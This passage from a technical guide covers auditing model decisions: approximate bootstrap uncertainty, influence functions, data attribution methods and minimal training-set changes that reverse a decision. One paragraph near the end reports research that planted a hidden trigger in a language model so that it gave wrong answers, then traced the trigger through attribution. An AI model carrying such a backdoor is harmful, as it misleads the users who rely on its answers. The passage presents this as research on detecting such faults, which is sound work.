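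Schulam and Saria choose λ so that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, its curvature in the flattest direction, is at least 1. This rule makes the score depend on the units of the data. Suppose the three records list the feature in tens, as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An undamped fit gives every person the same prediction as before, but the Hessian is now 0.14, so the rule adds 0.86 of damping and the score falls from 0.20 to 0.03. An auditor who wants to read the score as a spread in the outcome's units needs to check how much of the curvature comes from damping.

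### Scarce or badly fitted neighbours

For large n, Schulam and Saria show that the squared score is approximately

Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, xᵢ) = [∇f(x, θ̂)ᵀH̃⁻¹∇f(xᵢ, θ̂)]².

With squared loss, rᵢ is the model's error on training example i. The factor k measures how similar that example is to the person under audit, as judged by the model. Two people with very different incomes can count as similar if their predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way. The derivation splits each example's gradient into rᵢ times ∇f(xᵢ, θ̂), then uses the fact that the bootstrap counts of different examples become nearly uncorrelated in a large sample. (The variance of each count is (n − 1)/n; the paper prints n/n − 1, a slip that makes no difference in the limit.)

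The score therefore rises when the model fits similar training cases badly. It also rises when such cases are scarce, because the Hessian then has little curvature in the directions that affect this person's prediction. If each of the three records appeared ten times, the score at x = 2 would fall from 0.20 to 0.06. With the original three records, the score at x = 20, far beyond any of them, is 2.0.

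The *Laplace approximation* comes from Bayesian statistics and models the plausible parameters as a normal distribution centered on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹. Its variance for the prediction is ∇f(x)ᵀH̃⁻¹∇f(x), which does not include the errors rᵢ. If the noise has variance 1, the standard deviation for the three records is 0.53. If the third outcome were 3 instead of 4, all three records would lie on one line and RUE's score would drop to zero, but the Laplace standard deviation would still be 0.53.

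The *sandwich estimator*, a standard tool for models that may have the wrong form, estimates the variance of a prediction f(x) as ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹∇f(x). Apart from the damping, this is RUE's large-sample formula. An auditor who needs only a variance can compute it without random draws. The draws are useful when the prediction curves strongly with the parameters, or when the auditor wants the share of decisions that cross a threshold.

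A flexible network that fits every outcome perfectly has rᵢ = 0 throughout, so RUE would give it an instability of zero. That score can be badly misleading, because in the COMPAS experiments the models that fitted their training records most closely also had the decisions that changed most under resampling. Nodet and George address this by replacing each training error with rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), which estimates the model's error on that example had it not trained on it. With very little data, this correction can overestimate instability. For the three records, it gives a standard deviation of 0.46, nearly twice the bootstrap's 0.24.

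### Schulam and Saria's experiments

Schulam and Saria used the same small network, with one hidden layer of 50 units and fixed settings, on all eight regression data sets. They split each data set into training and test cases twenty times. They trained on 90 per cent of the cases in the four smaller data sets, but on only about 600 cases in the four larger ones, because uncertainty scores matter most when data are scarce.

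The first experiment, the error-detection test described earlier, compared RUE with three other methods. One was the Laplace approximation. Another measured how densely the training cases surround the person in terms of raw features. The third, Bootstrap SGD, takes a single small gradient step on each resample and ignores the Hessian. RUE usually had the highest area under the ROC curve (AUC), though no method's AUC reached 0.56 on the power-plant data.

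The second experiment tested whole predictive distributions. For each person, Schulam and Saria formed a bell curve around the prediction, with a variance equal to the squared score plus a constant noise variance estimated from the training errors. The table shows the negative log likelihood, which is lower when the distribution gives more probability to the true outcomes.

| Data set | RUE | Laplace | Bootstrap SGD | Deep ensemble |
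|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| Concrete | 3.36 | 4.09 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.40 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.32 | −1.19 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.33 | −2.74 | −3.01 | −4.17 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| Wine quality | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

Deep ensembles trained for the purpose did better than RUE on all eight data sets. Schulam and Saria took the ensemble figures from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not direct, and RUE's networks may have had less training data on the four larger sets. That can't explain the result on the yacht data, where RUE's networks trained on 90 per cent of the cases. RUE and Bootstrap SGD performed almost equally well on most data sets, probably because the constant noise term accounts for most of the width of both distributions.

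Both experiments tested how well RUE's score relates to errors and outcomes, but neither compared RUE's spread with the spread from an actual bootstrap. RUE is meant to approximate the bootstrap spread, and an auditor needs that spread to call a decision arbitrary.

### Conditions for the approximation

The loss has to be smooth in the parameters. Decision trees and random forests change in jumps, so the formula can't be used to audit them. It also can't cover a preliminary step such as screening features, because a small change in weights either leaves the chosen features unchanged or replaces one.

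Training also has to end close to a minimum. Schulam and Saria weaken this requirement by allowing the gradient at θ̂ to be a constant other than zero. But their derivation assumes that retraining on other data would stop with the same gradient, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. When Giordano and colleagues clustered gene-expression data, several common optimisers stopped at points with fairly large gradients, and the approximation did poorly there. It matched exact refitting much better after they switched to an optimiser that uses second derivatives.

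The approximation also requires an invertible Hessian. A network with more parameters than training examples often doesn't have one, which is why damping is so common. With d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries, and inverting it takes about d³ operations. For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁴ entries. Giordano and colleagues handled about 39,000 parameters only because most entries of their Hessian were zero. Fitting their model took 42 seconds, and computing the Hessian took 360 seconds.

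Finally, the new weights must not change the training problem much. In a big sample, a bootstrap draw barely changes the average gradient and curvature, even though it sets more than a third of the weights to zero. The omissions and repeats nearly cancel. The approximation becomes unreliable when a few records supply most of the curvature for one person's prediction, as the third record does in the example.

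### Error bounds

Giordano and colleagues made this last condition precise. Suppose that the new weights change the average gradient and the average Hessian by at most δ, at every parameter value under consideration. If δ is small enough, the distance between the approximate and the exact parameters is at most

2 C² K δ²,

where C is a limit on the size of the inverse Hessian. The constant K grows with the number of parameters, the size of the weights and the speed at which the Hessian changes. An auditor can calculate these constants from the data at hand. The theorem also allows individual gradients to be very large as long as their average square stays bounded, whereas many earlier results required a limit on every one.

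The change the auditor wants to estimate is roughly proportional to δ, so an error proportional to δ² gets smaller relative to that change as δ shrinks. If the gradients are bounded, removing a fixed number of examples from n changes the parameters by an amount of order 1/n, and the approximation's error is of order 1/n². For a bootstrap draw, δ is typically of order 1/√n, so the relative error shrinks more slowly as n grows. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for extreme weights, such as putting all the weight on the most unusual record.

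In practice, these guarantees require a lot of data. For linear regression with random features, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) calculate in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that the bound applies only when the number of removed examples is below about n/d², where n is the number of records and d is the number of features. With 100 features, it takes on the order of 10,000 records to cover the removal of one. In logistic regression, the curvature also approaches zero as the parameters grow, so the inverse Hessian can grow without bound unless the analyst restricts the parameters or adds a penalty.

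Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, found that the usual penalties are too weak to help. Under favourable assumptions, the older type of bound gets worse as n grows. Their own theorem requires good behaviour only near the end point of the Newton step. For logistic regression with random features and n much larger than d², removing one example gives the influence function a relative error of about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the Newton step a smaller relative error of about √d/n. In linear regression without a penalty, d/n is also the average leverage.

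Dividing each influence by 1 − hᵢ corrects much of the difference. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this rescaling with logistic regression on five classification tasks, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set. Plain influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled ones stayed close to the retraining results. The plain and rescaled estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered features or when regularisation was strong. On one task, with 1,800 pictures and 2,048 features, the plain estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation.

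### Neural networks

After Koh and Liang's paper, researchers tried influence functions on larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also varied with the strength of the penalty on the parameters and the choice of test case. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought the cause was still unclear and examined how the estimates were being tested, starting with models that meet the method's assumptions.

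*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argues that an influence-function estimate for a neural network is closer to the result of adjusting the trained network than to the result of full retraining. The adjustment discounts one example while keeping the network's parameters and other predictions near their current values. This is a weaker counterfactual for an auditor, because a network trained from scratch on other data could turn out quite different. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the whole training run.

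More recent work uses the approximation mainly to estimate uncertainty. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, applied a related formula to a large weather-forecasting data set, keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) uses influence to build a type of prediction interval designed to carry coverage guarantees. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, instead use uncertainty to estimate influence. They fine-tune many slightly perturbed copies of a model and infer an example's influence from how its loss varies with the test case's loss across the copies.

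Nodet and George compared estimates directly with retraining, which Schulam and Saria had not done. They trained a small network on a simulated curve, then retrained it on 100 entirely new data sets. The estimate based on leave-one-out errors closely matched the variation across those networks, including in regions with few cases or extra noise. A simpler estimate that assumes the same noise everywhere was far too low where cases were rare.

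The ratio of the two estimates also indicates why a prediction is unstable. In two datasets of small images, Nodet and George gave random labels to one class and removed another from the training data. The ratio identified test images from the mislabelled class almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99. Neither estimate identified the missing class as reliably, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.80. An auditor could use the ratio to judge whether a lender should clean up contradictory records, but would have weaker evidence about whether the lender needs more data on a certain type of borrower.

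On CIFAR-10 photographs, the leave-one-out estimate detected misclassified images with an AUC of 0.86 for one type of network and 0.75 for another. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.88 and 0.80, but training it took hours, while the estimate took minutes. To make the calculation feasible, Nodet and George approximated the curvature matrix one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers. This can produce leverages above 1, which true leverages never exceed. They therefore capped them at 0.9999, where the correction multiplies an example's training error by 10,000. They trained their classifiers with squared loss on targets of 1 and −1, and left classifiers that output probabilities, as most modern ones do, to future work.

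## Predicting the effect of removing particular training examples

Retraining on bootstrap draws shows how often the decision about the applicant changes, and the same models can help explain why. If most of the draws that led to refusal lack the same few records, the approval probably depends on those records. *Data attribution* makes this precise by predicting how one output of a model depends on particular training examples.

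### Scores that add up

Nearly all attribution methods give each training example a number, then predict the effect of removing a group by adding its members' numbers. Influence functions work this way because they are first-order estimates. For the lender with 50 records, the influence function assigns +0.0076 to each repaid loan and −0.0124 to each default. Removing the branch with eight repaid loans and two defaults should therefore lower the applicant's score by 8 × 0.0076 − 2 × 0.0124, or 0.036, to 0.584. Retraining gives 0.575, so the estimated change is a fifth too small, but it correctly predicts a refusal.

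Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the usual test of such predictions, the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS). To compute it for one test case, a researcher:

1. draws many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size;
2. retrains on each subset and records the model's output for the test case;
3. predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset;
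4. calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

An LDS of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training set, and averaged the score over 2,000 test cases. They trained five models on each subset and averaged their outputs to reduce the noise from random seeds.

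Because the LDS compares only ranks, a method can have a perfect LDS and still be badly wrong about the size of an effect. Suppose the lender removes 25 of its 50 records at random. The influence function predicts exactly half of the true change every time, so its LDS is 1. If 17 of the 25 removed records are repaid loans, it predicts a score of 0.59, while retraining gives 0.56. An auditor who wants to know whether a score crosses a threshold needs the size to be right.

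The use of random subsets is another limitation, since an auditor usually wants to know the effect of removing a particular group of examples, such as one branch's loans. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore ran a second test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They removed the examples that a method ranked highest for a test case, retrained the model, and checked whether it now misclassified that case.

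### Regression on retrained models

The most direct way to obtain the scores is to fit them to the results of retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train a model on each of many random subsets and record its output for one test case. They then fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset. In the notation used earlier, the regression is

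f(w) ≈ β₀ + β₁w₁ + … + βₙwₙ,

and the coefficient βᵢ is the score of example i. The fit includes a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This builds in the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few examples.

Ilyas and colleagues recorded the *margin*, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. Recording only whether each model was right would discard how close it came to the other answer, and linear regression handles continuous outputs better. If the person whose decision is being audited is in the training set, the regression has to leave out every subset that includes their record.

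A bootstrap audit with 101 models produces far too few results to estimate a coefficient for each of 50,000 training images. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day and the whole batch in about a week. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images, so each further case takes little extra computation. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of the retrained networks.

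Repeatedly retraining a large model takes too much compute to be practical, but many lenders and hospitals use small models that can be retrained quickly. The regression also doesn't require gradients, so an auditor can apply it to decision trees and random forests.

### Projected gradients

TRAK aims for the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. It treats each network as a logistic regression whose features are the network's own gradients. For a classifier with two outcomes, the steps are:

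1. Replace the network's output with its first-order Taylor expansion around the trained parameters. Each training example then has one feature per parameter, namely the gradient of the output for that example.
2. Multiply these gradients by a random matrix to produce much shorter lists of numbers. A classic result in mathematics guarantees that this approximately preserves the similarities between them.
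3. Score each training example with an established leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, in simplified form.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and combine the results.
5. Reduce all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, using whichever cut-off gives the best LDS.

For a single network, step 3 gives example i the score

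φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where φ is the shortened gradient for the person under audit, φᵢ is the one for example i, and Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples. The last factor contains pᵢ, the probability that the network gives to the example's recorded outcome. It plays the part of the training error rᵢ in RUE, so an example that the network already predicts with near certainty gets a score close to zero.

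The full leave-one-out formula also divides by a leverage term, like the 1 − hᵢ that Rubinstein and Hopkins found important. Park and colleagues dropped it because it made little difference in their experiments. The LDS is a weak test of that choice, since underestimating every effect by the same factor would leave the ranks unchanged.

TRAK needs the gradient of every training example under each network, but it can reuse those gradients for any number of test cases. Across image and text classifiers, its LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, and it used on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

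### Following the training run

Influence functions assume that training reached a minimum, and most neural networks stop before that. *Unrolling* avoids the assumption by tracking the effect of an example through each step of training. Let dₖ be the rate at which the parameters at step k change with the weight of example i. Before training d₀ is zero, and differentiating the ordinary gradient-descent update gives

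dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)dₖ − (η/B)∇ℓᵢ(θₖ),

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, B is the number of examples in each batch, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The second term applies only at steps where example i is in the batch. The first term carries forward the effect of its earlier appearances, which later steps can amplify or wear away.

Suppose the lender's model starts training at θ = 0, moves a tenth of the way towards the average outcome at each step, and stops after ten steps, at 0.404. Repeating those steps with one default's weight set to zero raises the score by 0.0033, and unrolling gives the same figure. The influence function, applied to the unfinished model as if training had converged, gives 0.0081, about two and a half times the actual change.

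Full unrolling requires storing the parameters from every training step, which is impractical for a large model. Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature have a constant statistical distribution within each one. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE also treats gradients and curvature as independent of each other. Each segment then needs only a formula similar to the influence function. Bae and colleagues used six *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

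SOURCE can also handle training in stages. If a lender takes a model trained on national credit data and continues training it on its own files, an auditor can estimate the effect of removing a record from the first stage alone. An influence function computed on the combined data would rely on the false assumption that the final model is optimal for both stages. In Bae and colleagues' tests on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling, SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than existing methods. SOURCE requires checkpoints, but a developer may have kept only the final model.

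### Exact differentiation through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, without assuming anything about segments. It concerns one specific model, so the auditor fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. After the forward training run, MAGIC works backwards:

1. It starts from the gradient of the person's prediction with respect to the final parameters.
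2. At each earlier step, it reloads the state of training and the batch, and calculates how much the weight of each example in that batch contributed to the prediction through that step.
3. It converts the gradient into one with respect to the previous state and moves back a step.
4. At the start of the run, it adds up the contributions of each example.

Storing every state would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps only a few and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it stores about log T states and performs T + T log T steps of computation.

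Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and responses, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the other methods' predictions to plot them on the same chart.

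Some of the gap probably arises because TRAK predicts the average result of retraining with fresh random choices, while this test used a single run with those choices fixed. MAGIC also became less accurate when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20 per cent of the data, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original weights.

The method works only if training is *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. Developers can often find a smooth variant, but an auditor who uses one is no longer examining the model that made the decision. A simpler remedy is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of any data used before then. The auditor also needs full access to the training run, including the code, the data in their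 original order and the random choices.

MAGIC's third limit is computing time, because each prediction needs its own backward pass. One pass takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, or about 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network. For a single prediction, that is 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, a version of the influence function that approximates the curvature layer by layer. But MAGIC takes twice as long for two people, while the other methods take hardly any longer as the number of people grows. MAGIC is therefore better suited to investigating one complaint, and TRAK to surveying thousands of decisions.

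### Many predictions and long runs

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to analyze many predictions. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can measure how training examples affect a weighted combination of several people's predictions as easily as a single prediction. After each pass, the paper's SPELL algorithm chooses the next combination to capture as much as possible of what remains unmeasured, giving every prediction equal importance. It then estimates each person's scores from all the passes, using an extra forward calculation for each.

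For 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 1 per cent of the training data removed, SPELL achieved an average LDS of 0.34 using 50 passes and 0.45 using 100. Running a separate pass for every image gave 0.91, while running passes for only 50 images and extrapolating to the rest gave 0.22. SPELL is thus the best option for a large group when only a few passes are practical, but an LDS of 0.34 is too low to support a finding about one person. If only a few decisions are in dispute, the auditor should run a separate pass for each.

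*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models as they learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training data was web text, and the other half was worked examples, basic arithmetic facts, verbal explanations and short pieces of code. The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

In a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. This compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient produced finite scores, but their LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds, statistically indistinguishable from chance with 12 subsets per seed.

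Short stretches of training gave much better results. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues examined four windows of 100 steps, from before the skill appeared until the model had largely mastered it. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three, with the lowest value just as the skill began to appear. In a smaller model, a window of 400 steps had an LDS of −0.08, although its batches also differed in size. An accurate result for a short window describes only the effect of removing data from those steps, not from all of training.

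The scores of individual blocks of text also did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data were more stable, with worked examples and basic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A model retrained without the worked examples solved none of the 200 problems, while one retrained without the same amount of random data solved 148. An auditor of a lender's neural network may likewise get a repeatable answer about a branch or a year of records even if the ranking of individual loans changes from run to run.

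### Choosing the counterfactual

Attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently, and approximation error explains only part of this. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that the methods partly estimate different quantities. Every influence score involves three choices: which behaviour to measure, how to change the data, and how the model is assumed to be retrained afterwards.

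To separate these choices from approximation error, Li and colleagues used a regularised logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for them to compute the true effects. Changing any of the three choices could change the exact ranking:

- **Behaviour.** Effects on the loss and effects on the raw score for the correct class ranked the training examples quite differently.
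- **Data change.** Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and the difference depended on the size of the increase.
- **Retraining.** The effect of a single further training step was almost uncorrelated with the effect of training again to the optimum.

Deleting a training example and correcting it can have different effects, even in the lender's simple model. Deleting one repaid loan lowers the applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.612, but correcting that loan's record to a default lowers it to 0.60. An auditor who suspects that a clerk mistyped the outcome should estimate the effect of correcting it.

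Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions with answers and explanations. Some training examples had the wrong answer, and others had a mismatched explanation. Methods that measured the model's score for the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94. When the same methods measured the loss on the explanation, their average precision fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations. One method reached 0.60 with it, compared with 0.24 when using the answer's margin over the closest alternative.

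No measure of behaviour was best for every method. On CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong, switching from the loss to the raw class score raised one method's average precision for finding the wrong labels from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered another's from 0.54 to 0.42. Random guessing would give about 0.20. An auditor can at least rule out clearly unsuitable measures. In a credit case, the auditor needs to measure the applicant's score relative to the approval threshold. The loss is a poor substitute because it also depends on whether the applicant later repaid.

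### Evidence from language models

Retraining a large language model to check an attribution score usually takes too much compute, so researchers often judge the scores by whether the top-ranked examples look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a stricter test by training their own models, which were similar in design to GPT-2, on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which ties the behaviour to the missing sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences scored as most influential had the property.

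The results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten had the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent. For facts, it was 35 per cent on one collection of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three methods tested. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed per model and left out SOURCE and MAGIC because both scale poorly to many test items.

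A sentence without the property can still have influenced the model, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the counterfactual predictions. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Removing every sentence that mentioned both, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on the facts covered in Wikipedia by just 3.2 percentage points. The models could apparently guess many answers from other text.

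Sindlinger and colleagues also compared the influence scores with BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 found reflexive sentences perfectly, tied with the best influence method on one other construction, and did worse on everything else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that earlier studies also disagreed about which approach was better, and differed in too many ways to tell why.

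Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from. On simple facts about made-up functions, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's share almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

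When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them barely changes the model's predictions, so each should get a small score. But irrelevant documents received higher scores, an error that Yu and colleagues traced to two features of the usual calculation. First, the standard loss multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that word, so the words the model has learned best contribute almost nothing. Second, averaging over a whole document dilutes the contribution of the few words that state the fact.

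Dropping the factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained. Accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the corrected loss, compared with 8 per cent with the original loss.

Removing influential examples doesn't always have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence on this behaviour, then deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a large and consistent effect,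 greater than rewriting those in random examples. The influence scores identified examples whose content affected the behaviour, but they poorly predicted the effect of removing those examples.

Li and colleagues had more success with deletion when they planted a hidden trigger that made Qwen3-8B give a wrong answer. Deleting the top-ranked 10 per cent of examples cut the trigger's success rate from 81 per cent to about 5 per cent. The planted examples were the only source of that behaviour, whereas a tendency such as declining to answer probably comes from many parts of the data. Attribution is therefore most reliable for tracing a localised fault, like the readmission error that Koh and Liang planted in hospital records.

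### From a list of examples to a finding about one decision

A list of the ten most influential records can look more precise than it is. All 31 repaid loans in the lender's file have the same effect on the applicant's score, so any "top ten" would be an arbitrary selection from them. A record can also matter without appearing on the list if the file contains a near copy of it. Before drawing conclusions from individual entries, an auditor should check how quickly the influence scores decline down the list and what share of the total influence the top few records account for.

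The list is more useful for choosing which group of records to test. If many of the top entries share a branch, a date or a data supplier, the auditor can remove that whole group, retrain, and see whether the decision changes. Retraining once usually takes far less compute than the attribution did, and it measures the effect instead of estimating it. With a neural network, the auditor has to retrain several times both with and without the group, because a new random seed could also change the decision.

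The auditor also needs to know how often removing other records would have had the same effect. Removing the branch's ten loans reverses the approval, but removing ten random records also reverses it about 17 per cent of the time, because the score was close to the threshold. The auditor can report that the approval depended on the branch's records, but has little basis for calling that branch exceptional.

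## Finding the smallest data change that reverses a decision

Data attribution starts from a group of training records and predicts what would happen without them. An auditor can also start from the opposite decision about a person and look for the smallest set of records whose removal, followed by retraining, would produce it. This is called the *minimal reversing set*. In a second version, called relabelling, the auditor keeps every record but changes the recorded outcomes of the chosen ones.

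Suppose a share p of the lender's n matched borrowers repaid, and the approval threshold is t. The lender refuses the applicant if we remove more than n(p − t)/(1 − t) repaid loans from the file, or relabel more than n(p − t) of them as defaults. With p = 0.62 and t = 0.60, these limits are 5 per cent and 2 per cent of the file, which matches the three removals or two relabellings already found for 50 records. Relabelling takes fewer changes because each one adds a default as well as removing a repaid loan.

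### Searching by estimated effect

The lender's repaid loans are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which three the auditor removes. When records differ, an exact search requires retraining the model once for each combination of records that could be removed. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that trying every set of 16 households in a study of 16,500, at one second per set, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

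Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, replace this search with a sum of influence estimates:

1. Estimate how much the person's predicted probability would change if each training example were absent.
2. Sort the examples so that those whose removal moves the probability furthest towards the threshold come first.
3. Add up the estimated changes until the total carries the probability across the threshold. The examples counted so far are the candidate set. If the total never gets that far, the search has failed.
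4. Retrain without the candidate set and check whether the decision reverses.

A refined version adjusts the model's parameters as if the candidate set had been removed, re-estimates the effects of the set's members, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on five text classification tasks, using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. The table shows their results with features from BERT, a pretrained language model. Sizes are averages over the cases where the search found a set, and percentages are of all test cases.

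| Task | Training examples | Set found | Size, simple | Reversed, simple | Size, refined | Reversed, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 484 | 76% | 303 | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 9% | 484 | 9% | 135 | 8% |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 83% | 524 | 78% | 327 | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 53% | 546 | 49% | 239 | 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 90% | 858 | 73% | 569 | 68% |

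The refined sets averaged between 1 and 4.4 per cent of the training data, and for many test cases a few dozen examples were enough. But the smaller sets reversed the prediction less often when the model was retrained, probably because they contained no extra examples to make up for errors in the estimates. On tweets, about a quarter of the refined sets didn't reverse the prediction, so an auditor still has to retrain the model to check the result.

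If a set passes the check, removing that many records can reverse the decision, though a smaller set may exist. A failed search is only weak evidence that no set would reverse it. In the essay task, which was to decide whether an essay deserved an A, the search failed for about nine essays in ten. But removing every training essay graded below an A would leave a model that had seen only As and would presumably give every essay an A. The search missed this set because the estimated changes were too small to reach the threshold.

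Some predictions that the model made with high confidence also had small reversing sets, so an auditor can't infer the size of the set from the model's confidence alone. In one case, removing a single training essay changed a student's grade to an A. The student had written about a brave cyclist, while the training essay discussed the mood of a memoir. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student could contest the grade by arguing that the memoir essay was irrelevant.

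That argument is weaker when several different sets would each reverse the decision. Any three of the lender's 31 repaid loans form a minimal reversing set, so there are 4,495 such sets.

### Relabelling instead of removing

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the search to relabel examples instead of removing them. They estimate the effect of relabelling an example from the difference between its gradients under the two labels, then sort the examples and add them to the set as before. Relabelling took far fewer changes than removal. On a data set of 21,120 consumer loans, reversing a prediction took an average of 67 relabelled records, compared with 440 removed records for the refined removal search. On hate speech, the figures were 49 and 412.

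According to the paper's abstract, relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of training points can always reverse a prediction. But when the model was retrained, relabelling the chosen examples reversed only 39 to 87 per cent of test predictions, depending on the data set and type of features. The figure for the loan data was 49 per cent.

A reversing set can also include correct records. Yang, Xu and Yu switched 30 per cent of the training labels, then searched for sets of records whose relabelling or removal would correct the resulting errors. In the hate speech data, 87 per cent of the examples in the relabelling sets had wrong labels, but in the loan data only about 34 per cent did, close to the 30 per cent in the training data as a whole. The removal sets for loans were twice as large as the relabelling sets, but about 63 per cent of their records had wrong labels. An auditor who suspects clerical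 errors still has to check each selected record against its source.

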